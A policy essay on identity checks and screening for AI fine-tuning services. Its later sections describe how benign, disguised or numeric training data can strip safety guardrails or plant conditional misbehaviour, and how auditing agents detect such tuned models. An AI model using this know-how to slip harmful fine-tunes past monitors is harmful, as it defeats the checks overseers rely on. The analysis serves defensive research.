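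On this view, a threshold that misses a $200 tuning job is working as intended. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count because the research linking computation to performance concerns pre-training, and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The largest share they know of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The running example would add 0.0004% to a base model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers also tune the same base model repeatedly, so a duty to measure and test every version would be very burdensome and would cover many more companies.

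*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also calls thresholds simple but imprecise, and values them for selecting models that deserve attention. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. This is a good reason to watch the largest runs, but it helps less when a capability already exists in an open-weight model and the concern is who can strengthen it and for what purpose.

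*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports using a compute threshold as a filter, but projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator short of staff would want to raise the threshold, while better tuning methods give a reason to lower it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, thresholds also give companies one more reason to use less computation. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a less capable model. Fine-tuning weakens that reply, because the customer starts with a model that somebody else has already trained.

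### Duties on the developer or the deployer

If thresholds exempt small jobs, the duties for those jobs must fall on someone else. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares rules for the developers of base models with rules for the people who modify them. A modification can raise risk, even unintentionally, by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. But those who modify models are numerous, range from individuals to large corporations, and may know too little about the base model to judge what they have changed.

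The base model's developer is better placed than a fine-tuning platform to test for misuse, because it knows how it trained the model and has usually built tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, it can fine-tune the model as a hostile customer might and see what the model can then do. Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning for this reason, with further tests from time to time instead of on every version. One evaluation then serves all the model's customers. A platform that tested every adapter would have to repeat the work for each job, often knowing less about the model than its developer does.

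A developer that tunes its own closed model can also monitor the model afterwards. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse their APIs' inputs and outputs, and restrict features or access when an enhancement looks risky. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to build in safeguards and limit certain modifications. They warn that developers might restrict too much in response, and that a regulator might have no direct way to intervene if the safeguards failed.

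Most of these advantages disappear when the developer publishes the weights, so its main remaining control is the decision whether to publish. Meta can test a Llama model before release, but when the firm in the running example tunes that model on Together AI, Meta doesn't hold the firm's account or see its data. Nor can it recall the copies or enforce limits on how people modify them. Meta can only use its tests to predict what tuned versions will do, and Davidson and colleagues warn that measured capabilities are only a lower bound, because later methods may bring out more.

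Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for base-model developers will have to address modification. They would place direct duties only on modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, and would start with voluntary guidance. This order is reasonable for closed models, but with open weights, neither a developer's tests nor guidance can stop someone who means harm.

The other candidate is the deployer, the company that puts the finished model to use. Heim and Koessler argue that many harms, such as bias in hiring or education, depend on the application, and that rules for these harms should follow the type of application, not the amount of computation. For example, a rule on medical software could apply to a model tuned to predict the need for dialysis wherever the tuning took place, and neither the cloud provider nor the platform would need to identify anyone. But such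 a rule works best on companies that deploy their products openly. Someone who tunes a model for fraud will not declare the application, so investigators will need another way to find them.

### What identity checks cost

The fullest public argument about identity checks concerned rented computing, not fine-tuning. In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Many groups that responded shared its goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but disliked the method.

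Privacy was one objection. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) had reservations about the duty to report subscriber information. The technology-policy think tank ITIF warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that customers would have to hand over sensitive material such as scans of identity documents. ITIF also doubted that the information would help much, because what helps in responding to an attack depends on the context. The same doubt applies to fine-tuning, because a name and address reveal little about what a dataset will teach a model. The Consumer Choice Center argued in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks would also threaten free speech and commerce online.

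Cloud companies and their allies focused on cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. The i2Coalition, a trade group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized, asked the government to reconsider in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law-firm briefing by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, notes that the plan covered rented servers and also services that deliver web pages and look up internet addresses. The plan also involved audits and government approval of each provider's identity programme.

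ITIF expected American cloud providers to become less competitive. If they did, customers might go to providers in other countries, and the United States would lose the business and the records. Fine-tuning customers could leave more easily than most, because many platforms offer the same open-weight models, a job may last only hours, and the customer can often take the fine-tuned model away.

Supporters of identity checks can answer some of these objections. The comments addressed a rule for a large part of the internet's infrastructure, and a rule for fine-tuning platforms alone would cover far fewer companies. Platforms already hold billing details, and they could check an account once and spread the cost over all its later jobs. A check that stops few abuses may still help investigators trace one. The Chamber and the i2Coalition also speak for companies that would have to pay, so their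 claims about the burden need support from independent figures. The privacy objection doesn't depend on who makes it, but a light check that collected no identity documents would partly meet it.

Heim and Koessler defend the earlier KYC scheme for compute providers because it would affect only a handful of companies. This defence fits fine-tuning less well, since a scheme for fine-tuning customers would affect many more. The think tank IST has explored a different compromise, already allowed for in the 2024 plan, under which providers that run a programme to deter abuse could be exempt from the identity requirement. Several providers might share a programme, which would help small platforms. For fine-tuning, this would shift the emphasis from identifying customers to detecting harmful jobs.

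### Five questions that divide the views

Some of this disagreement is about how much privacy or business to give up for safety, and much of the rest depends on facts and law.

A legal duty to identify customers would add little and be inexpensive if fine-tuning platforms already learn from sign-up and payment who their customers are and whom those customers act for. If they don't, supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules have found a real gap, but filling it will be expensive.

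A record of the customer is more valuable if screening can't reliably catch harmful fine-tuning, whether it examines the data, the tuned model or the model's later use. If screening is reliable, platforms could leave most customers unidentified, as critics of KYC prefer.

The thresholds in AI laws may sometimes apply to a customer's fine-tuning job, or they may leave responsibility with the base model's developer. Heim and Koessler would leave responsibility with the developer. Hooker doubts that anyone can reliably count the compute used to train a model once several parties have worked on it.

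If United States export rules and proposals on rented computing cover only the cloud's direct tenant, and don't treat a fine-tuning service as a way of renting chips, a foreign company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to buy training done on them.

A customer turned away by a platform may be able to train elsewhere, on rented GPUs, on its own machines or with a provider abroad. The easier this is, the less any duty on platforms can achieve, and the more depends on the developer's decision to publish the weights.

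## Whether platforms know who is training

Every fine-tuning platform has some record of its customers, because a job can't start without an account. How useful that record is to an investigator depends on what the platform asked and whether it checked the answers. "Knowing the customer" can mean identifying a working account, a payer, a named individual, a legal entity or a beneficial owner, and a platform that has identified one may know nothing about the others.

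### Five levels of identification

A working account shows that somebody controls a login and an API key, the secret code that links a program's requests to that account. The payer is whoever's card or bank account covers the bill. A platform identifies a named individual by matching a person to an identity document, and a legal entity by finding the organisation in an official register. To identify the beneficial owner, it also has to find out who ultimately owns or controls the account holder.

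Suppose an analyst at the firm in the running example opens an account with her work email address and pays with a department card. The platform then has an account and a payer on record. If it asks for her passport, it can also identify her, but the passport doesn't show where she works. A company register would confirm that the firm exists, but not that she is authorized to act for it. To find out who owns the firm, the platform would need the firm's shareholder records, and perhaps those of its parent company.

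A customer's statement is also weaker evidence than a check, because anyone can type a company's name into a form. Terms of service make the statement a legal promise, so the platform has grounds to close the account if the statement is false, but it still has to find that out some other way.

### What Tinker's customers promise

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), as revised on 10 January, rely mainly on promises of this kind. A customer accepts the terms by clicking a button or by using the service. When a person signs up on behalf of a company, the company becomes the customer, and the person promises that they have the authority to bind it. The customer must ensure that everyone it allows to use Tinker gives accurate, complete and current account information.

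Customers must also provide accurate payment information, and they promise that they have the right to use the payment method they provide. A card may therefore be in another person's or company's name. Thinking Machines Lab can also give away credits as a promotion or grant, and a customer who uses only free credits may leave no payment record.

The terms forbid customers to impersonate anyone, misrepresent their affiliations, or hide their identity. Customers also may not resell the service, or buy, sell or transfer API keys without the company's written consent. The rule on keys supports all the others, because a key works for whoever holds it. If the firm sold its key, Tinker would record the buyer's training job as the firm's, and investigators would be led to the wrong party even if the account were fully verified.

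In a separate clause on sanctions and export controls, customers confirm that they are not on a restricted-party list kept by the US Commerce Department or the Treasury's sanctions office, or on similar lists such as those of the European Union and the United Kingdom. They also confirm that no listed party owns 50% or more of them or otherwise controls them, that they are not based in a country under comprehensive trade restrictions, and that they will not use Tinker for a prohibited purpose.

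A customer who accepts this clause assures Thinking Machines Lab that no listed party is the customer's majority owner. The company could check the customer's own name against the lists, but it doesn't learn the owners' names from the clause. If a government later listed one of those owners, the company would have nothing on file connecting that owner to the customer.

A customer's ownership can also change after sign-up. The customer may keep its agreement through a merger or sale without asking Thinking Machines Lab for consent, although the lab may end the agreement if the new owner is a competitor or uses the service very differently. The duty to keep account information current might cover a change of owner, but only if the account form asked about owners.

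Customers may use Tinker only for their "internal business purposes", which include work on their own products. That would cover a software company building a tuned model into its product, but it's less clear that it covers a contractor, such as a consultancy tuning a model for somebody else. The clauses on accounts and trade controls don't require the consultancy to name its client, so it could truthfully confirm that its own owners aren't on any list while working for a client that is. Doing that work would probably breach its promise to obey trade controls, but the platform might learn of the breach only if the consultancy admitted it or someone investigated.

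Thinking Machines Lab may do more than its published terms describe. Large customers can sign a separate enterprise agreement that overrides the standard terms, and a sales team negotiating one would normally learn which company it was dealing with. The company also reserves the right to monitor how customers use the service, but does not commit to doing so. The published terms establish only that customers must tell the truth about themselves, and describe no routine step for checking that they do.

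### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI has gone further by applying an identity check to one form of fine-tuning. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, a process customers had to complete to reach its more advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the process required a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

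Despite its name, this check mainly identified a person. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face. The post's author passed immediately. For the firm in the running example, a check like this would have identified the employee who uploaded their ID, but it wouldn't by itself have shown that the firm existed or had authorised the employee to act for it.

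OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* required verification for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model. The same post announced supervised fine-tuning of a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, without mentioning verification. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that this option was open to all paid API tiers. Customers therefore had to show an ID to train o4-mini by rewarding its answers, but apparently not to train GPT-4.1 nano on example answers. OpenAI based the check on the model and training method, which it could see, rather than on the purpose of the job.

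The requirement also put off at least one legitimate customer, a developer who replied to OpenAI's post hoping to use such features without providing a government ID because the risk felt slightly too high. This single comment is a small example of the lost business that critics of identity checks predict.

By August 2026 OpenAI had a procedure that could also identify a customer's legal entity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a customer may need identity verification, business verification or both. For business verification, the customer provides its registered name, address and official documents, and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number and for evidence that the applicant is authorized to apply. It may compare the answers with official business or tax records and screen the customer for risk.

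The evidence of authority connects the person to the company, which neither a passport nor a company register can do alone. But OpenAI's instructions don't mention beneficial owners or fine-tuning. Verification is also required only for particular features, so an applicant who fails can continue using whatever it already had access to.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it announced that new users could no longer open accounts, although existing users could run training jobs for some months. OpenAI therefore largely no longer has to decide which new tuning customers to verify, but its verification procedure shows that a large platform can check both people and companies.

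### Anthropic's checks on people and owners

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for identity documents in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check and stores the images, which Anthropic can consult when needed, for example to review an appeal.

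The check has a narrow scope. Anthropic says it applies to "a few use cases", and PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) refers to certain consumer uses. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* said the related change to the privacy policy, due to take effect on 8 July, affected only a small subset of users. Anthropic's instructions don't mention fine-tuning. The check identifies an individual but not that person's employer.

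A small fine-tuning platform could hire an outside company in the same way and avoid storing passports itself, but the privacy problem would move to that company. Gizmodo reports that Discord dropped a plan to use Persona after researchers found that Persona had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists.

A platform can also know a customer's name without knowing the fact that a law depends on, such as nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

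The order concerned the use of finished models, not fine-tuning. It is still strong evidence of what a leading developer knows about its customers, because Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to keep serving Americans if it could have identified them. But the order took effect immediately, and the company might have built a suitable check with several months' notice. An ordinary ID check would not have been enough because, as Gizmodo points out, driver's licences in most US states don't show citizenship and foreign nationals can obtain them.

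In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its ban on sales to places such as China to any organisation controlled from such a place through ownership, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The rule covers Anthropic's services in general and has no specific provision for fine-tuning. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer.

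### How bank checks on owners differ

Banks have to establish who owns their customers, while these companies mostly take the customer's word for it. The US Treasury's 25% test, described earlier, catches smaller holdings than the platforms' rules, which start at about half. The platforms also ask for different information. Banks ask who the owners are, while Tinker only has customers confirm that certain parties are not among their owners.

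Suppose three shareholders hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a company. A bank would need all three names, because each shareholder meets the 25% test. If the 40% shareholder were under sanctions but did not control the company in some other way, the company could still truthfully tell Tinker that no listed party owned 50% or more of it. Anthropic's threshold is slightly higher than Tinker's, at more than 50%. A customer owned exactly 50% by a listed party would fail Tinker's test, but if a Chinese company owned exactly 50% of a customer, Anthropic could rely only on its broader wording about control.

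Indirect ownership makes the calculation harder. If company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of the customer, A's share of the customer is

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

or 36%. But A controls B, and B controls the customer, so A can probably decide what the customer does. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company would multiply the shares or follow the chain of majority control, though its wording about control suggests the second. Either method requires information about B as well as the customer, and B may be registered in a country that doesn't publish such records.

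If a fine-tuning platform asked customers to list their owners, as banks do, it could check those names against sanctions lists now and again later. This would add cost and require the platform to hold personal data on people who have never used it. None of the published procedures described here for Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI or Anthropic includes this as a routine step.

### When the customer has customers of its own

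Resale adds another company between the customer and the model's developer. Amazon Bedrock offers many developers' models through a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the developers Anthropic and Cohere are the legal sellers of their own models there, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models. A customer with one AWS account can therefore have contracts with several companies.

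The Bedrock terms for Claude, dated August 2025, require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Anthropic can therefore ask who a customer is, but the terms don't require an answer before sign-up. They also incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions, so the rule on ownership may apply to Bedrock customers too. The terms don't mention fine-tuning.

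Bedrock customers may build Claude into products for their own customers and users, but they can't resell access to Claude without Anthropic's approval. They are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. Their users must follow Anthropic's policies, but the terms don't require Bedrock customers to tell Anthropic who those users are.

Cohere's terms anticipate fine-tuning, since the company gives up any claim to own the changes that a customer's tuning makes to its models. The customer pays the cloud provider, which hosts the service. Cohere receives usage figures, but it receives the customer's data only if the customer provides it when asking for support. The terms don't specify whether the usage figures identify the customer by name. The model's developer may therefore know that somebody is using its model heavily without knowing what that customer is training it to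 do.

Cohere tries to control its customers' users by making the customers responsible for them. If a user breaks the rules, the customer must report the breach and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off. This gives the customer a reason to know its users, but it doesn't tell Cohere who they are. It also works only if the customer notices the breach and reports it.

After the June order on Anthropic's models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a restriction on foreign nationals can cover people who use a company's internal tools or products that send requests to Claude in the background, as well as people who log in to Claude directly. The firm advised companies to work out which of their employees, contractors and affiliates had access, since each company was better placed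 than Anthropic to find out.

The same arrangement arises in paid fine-tuning when the firm in the running example orders its model through another company's software. The software company would have to pass the firm's details to the platform, or at least record them and produce them when asked. A law that placed identity duties only on platforms would miss this customer unless it also made platforms require this in their contracts.

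The table shows which facts each practice establishes. "Not stated" means the company's document doesn't address the point, although the company may do more in practice.

| Practice | Working account | Payer | Named individual | Legal entity | Beneficial owner | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker's terms, January 2026 | Customer promises accurate details | Customer promises accurate details | Customer promises not to hide its identity | Person signing promises authority to act | Customer promises that no listed party owns 50% or more, or controls it | Covered |
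| OpenAI's verification | Needed to apply | Not stated | Checked with a physical ID, and a selfie if requested | May be checked against official records | Not stated | Identity check required in 2025 for reinforcement tuning of o4-mini |
| Anthropic's ID check | Applies to some users | Not stated | Checked with a physical ID, and sometimes a selfie | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Majority owners from unsupported regions barred; method of checking not stated | Not stated |
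| Claude through Bedrock | Customer responsible for all activity | Customer responsible for fees | Customer must help verify its identity on request | Person signing promises authority to act | Possibly covered by Anthropic's regional policy | Not stated |
| Cohere through Bedrock | Login details not to be shared | Customer pays the cloud provider | Not stated | Person signing promises authority to act | Not stated | Anticipated in the terms |

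### What fraudulent accounts reveal

The best evidence of how little an account establishes about who is behind it comes from the use of models, not from fine-tuning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which trains one model on another model's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 670 per account, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

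These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and argues that the findings justify the chip export controls it supports. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had publicly responded by the time it was published. Anthropic didn't say how many of the accounts had passed an identity check, so the figures can't be used to judge how well such checks work. If the figures are even roughly right, however, the promises in Anthropic's terms did not stop thousands of people or programs from using accounts that broke those terms.

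Anthropic eventually connected the accounts to the companies and expressed high confidence in the results. It relied on technical records of how the accounts behaved and, in some cases, on information from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. This supports the argument for keeping records, since investigators used the logs to identify people whom the sign-up process had not.

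This kind of tracing may be harder for a fine-tuning platform. Millions of exchanges across thousands of accounts leave many traces to compare, while the running example is one job on one account, worth about $200. The platform has the training data, which may reveal a lot about the job, but it has much less behaviour to help it work out who is behind the job.

The difference in scale also makes an ID check a bigger obstacle to a large network of accounts than to a single customer. OpenAI now lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. Under that rule, a network of 20,000 verified accounts would need 20,000 people willing to show their documents, or a very large supply of convincing forgeries, while someone buying one harmful fine-tuning job needs only one willing person.

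## Whether screening catches harmful fine-tuning

A platform that knows little about a customer can still screen the customer's fine-tuning job by checking the training data, the tuned model or the model's later use for signs of harm. Identity checks matter less when this screening works well.

### Where a platform can check

The cheapest time to stop a job is when the data is uploaded, because the platform hasn't yet used any chip time on it. A classifier, a program that labels text by type of harm with a level of confidence, can check every example in the file. For the firm in the running example, it would check 100 million tokens of internal documents and flag any violent or hateful passages. It labels what the text contains, which doesn't always predict what a model will learn from it.

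After training, the platform can send the tuned model harmful requests and count how often it complies. This measures the effect of the training directly, but only for the requests the platform thinks to try. The platform also has to run the test before the customer receives the weights.

A platform that still serves the finished model can also check requests and answers. These checks may reveal behaviour that no test anticipated, or a customer who trained a harmless model and then used it to cause harm.

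### What the large providers describe

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as it stood in November 2025, the company's Azure cloud checked customers' data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. If it found any of these above a set severity, the job failed and the customer learned which categories were responsible. Customers could not change the thresholds. Microsoft has said that it wants to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious ends, but none of the four categories specifically covers fraud or computer intrusion, so a collection of polite, well-written scam letters might pass.

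Amazon's cloud, AWS, also screens jobs against other companies' rules. An August 2026 version of AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that customers see when automated tests flag a job's materials as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. AWS tells them to check that their dataset complies with Anthropic's usage policies. A check like this gives a developer some protection when its model is tuned through a reseller, even though the developer may never learn who the customer is.

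OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, as it stood in June 2026, says the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including illegal advice, propaganda, threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds. OpenAI evidently checked training data too, because customers complained in 2025 that it had rejected their files as unsafe, but the guide doesn't explain the rules for that check.

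Azure tests the finished model by simulating a conversation and looking for the same four kinds of content as in its data check. Microsoft records only whether the model may be deployed, which protects the customer's confidentiality but leaves little evidence for investigators who later want to know how a harmful model passed. AWS appears to test tuned models as well. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (June 2026 version) warns that customers may have to pay for a failed tuning job if automated tests find that the model's responses break the terms set by the model's developer. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, so a false alarm costs an honest customer less on Azure.

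Screening can produce false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into steps for analysing it. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests, and so did a repeat of an earlier job that had passed with the same data and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this and suggested retrying rejected jobs after a day or two. One complaint can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a change on the platform's side can cause a job that previously passed to fail.

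Most large providers also describe checks on how models are used after fine-tuning. Microsoft says, in a document last revised in October 2025, that Azure filters requests and answers in real time for both original and fine-tuned models. If a separate system detects repeated signs of abuse, Microsoft may have AI models and, if necessary, its employees review a sample of the customer's traffic. OpenAI developed many of the models but does not receive the training data, requests or answers.

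AWS makes a weaker commitment. In June 2026 it said that it "may" run classifiers, with no human review, on models that customers had tuned on Bedrock. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* uses similar wording for models that customers build from Amazon's own Nova family. Under a later version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, dating from November 2026 and published for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, AWS keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. That version doesn't mention fine-tuned models.

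Google and OpenAI also describe safeguards for the use of their models in general. Google's *Responsible AI* covers safety filters for its Gemini models and a way to report abuse, while OpenAI's *Safety best practices* refers to safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. These descriptions don't establish whether Google checks training data or tests tuned models before release.

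### Platforms that leave the data to the customer

Tinker's terms, as revised in January 2026, give Thinking Machines Lab "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review. The company can remove content, and it can immediately suspend a customer for breaking its acceptable-use policy. Customers are responsible for their datasets and agree not to use the service for fraud, for promoting violence or hatred, or for anything else the company considers harmful.

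The policy also bars customers from uploading legally protected material such as health or financial information. Thinking Machines Lab could check this only by looking at the data, which customers may not want it to do. The company says it keeps customer content only as long as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. This is good for privacy, but the data used to fine-tune a harmful model may be deleted before anyone asks for it.

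Thinking Machines Lab's separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, forbids customers to use the company's own models to help create mass-casualty weapons, attack critical infrastructure or run scams, among other things. It also forbids removing a model's safety measures to do something the policy bans. The rules cover modified versions and still apply after a customer downloads the weights, but the policy doesn't describe any way of detecting a breach. If a customer tunes another company's open-weight model, that developer's terms apply, and Thinking Machines Lab is not a party to them.

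Tinker's design would make some checks harder to add. Customers can download their checkpoints, so testing them before release would mean delaying each download until the test was complete. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider would also have to check the data without access to the customer's scoring rule.

Nscale, another cloud company that sells fine-tuning, divides duties with its customers in a table called the *Shared Responsibility Model*. Customers are responsible for "training data content & quality", the configuration of each tuning job, and legal compliance. Nscale says it has no visibility into the substance of these decisions and can't take responsibility for them. But the same table makes Nscale responsible for storing datasets and running the training. Since Nscale has custody of the data, its lack of visibility is at least partly a choice about what to inspect.

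### Why reading the data is not enough

A platform that read every training example could still approve a harmful job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, that tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) apparently describes the same research. In one experiment, ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of the safety guardrails in two models, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The models then accepted many kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data. The researchers concluded that tuning had broadly removed the guardrails rather than taught the models new bad behaviour.

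A data check has a good chance of catching ten openly harmful examples, but it has nothing to find when the data is harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The tuned model then listed ways to destroy property in response to a request the original model had refused. The firm in the running example could accidentally weaken its model's refusals in the same way, and nothing in its documents would show it.

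Training on a narrow task can also cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment, and one of their datasets consisted of code with security flaws. Egler and colleagues tuned a GPT model on that dataset and tested it with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests on subjects such as malware, physical harm and illegal activity. Using GPT-4o to judge the answers, they found that the tuned model gave harmful ones, although the training examples contained only code.

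Another of Betley and colleagues' datasets also contained insecure code but presented it as educational material, and a model tuned on it did not develop the broader misbehaviour. A filter that recognised insecure code would probably treat both datasets alike, blocking a legitimate computer-security course along with the dangerous data. To tell them apart, the platform would have to test the finished models or understand how the context changes what a model learns from the code.

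Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass its traits to another model through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Egler and colleagues applied this by tuning a GPT model on number sequences produced by a misaligned model. The tuned model gave harmful answers, although anyone reading the dataset would have seen only numbers. Egler and colleagues consider this a less likely threat to commercial services because it may require a misaligned model with the same architecture as the tuned model. Accidental weakening is a more practical concern because it requires no special access or bad intent.

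Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately design training data to get past a platform's checks.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues tried to improve screening by combining the data check with tests of the tuned model. Their auditing agent is an AI model that investigates a tuning job. It can open individual training examples, obtain a summary of the whole dataset, question both the original and the tuned model, and run the HEx-PHI test. It can also adapt the test to what it finds in the data, and write short programs. It then scores the job's risk from 0 to 10, and the platform decides how high a score should raise an alarm.

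Adapting the test matters because some harmful models behave well under ordinary conditions. In one audit, a tuned model complied with 31% of harmful requests under the conditions its training had prepared it for, but only 0.7% under an ordinary instruction. A fixed test that used only that instruction would have missed almost all of the harmful behavior. The auditing agent used the training data to work out what to test.

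The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes from published research and five harmless ones. They had made all 13 from GPT models through OpenAI's service, and the harmful ones had got past existing defences. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the auditor because safeguards on the larger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. With the full set of tools and an alarm threshold of 9, it raised the alarm in 56.2% of audits of harmful models and 1% of audits of harmless ones.

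Simpler checks did much worse at the same false-alarm rate. The agent detected 23.1% of harmful cases when it could only read the data, and 19.4% when it could only run the standard test. With all its tools, it caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time, though subliminal learning was the hardest to detect.

These percentages are less reliable than one might expect from the number of audits. The false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means a single false alarm. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.03% and 5.4%. Small changes in the tools also changed the detection rate substantially. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a version that could read the data, question the models and run adapted tests detected 47.7% of harmful cases. Adding the dataset summary cut this to 4.2%, and then adding the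 ability to run programs raised it to 56.2%. A few high scores for harmless models may be enough to cause such swings.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model tuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely coherent or useful. The agent also gave high scores to a model tuned on data linking proteins to diseases, because it treated the data as false medical information. Both models counted as harmless in the experiment because nobody had built them to cause harm. A platform would have to decide whether to look for dangerous models or malicious customers, since the agent can detect a weakened safeguard but not whether the customer meant to weaken it.

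Egler and colleagues got better results by running ten audits of each job and having another agent review them. With access only to the data and the models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access. Each audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would therefore cost at least $10, or about 5% of the price of the $200 job in the running example. A platform might absorb that cost, but not for a job that costs a few cents.

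The experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well an agent would judge a reinforcement learning job. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a skilled adversary might succeed. They also say the detector needs more work before deployment because attackers could still often evade it. Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, so the company has the expertise to build an auditor, but Tinker's terms don't commit it to using one.

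Some researchers instead change the training itself, for example by adding safety examples or removing problematic data. This could help honest customers who would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident. But it is a poor fit for a service like Tinker, where customers write their own training programs and expect the platform to run them as written.

### How often an alarm would be right

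Malicious jobs are probably rare, and this makes even a fairly accurate detector hard to use. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f, and the share of all jobs that are malicious, p:

P(malicious | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 job in 10,000 is malicious. The screening documents from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS describe how a job can fail but don't give the number that have failed. Tinker's terms and Nscale's table don't give one either. A count of refused jobs would include false alarms and omit the malicious jobs that passed, but it would give researchers a starting point.

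In a million jobs, 100 would then be malicious. At the auditing experiment's rates, the agent would catch about 56 of these and miss 44. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest jobs, so only about 1 alarm in 179 would be correct.

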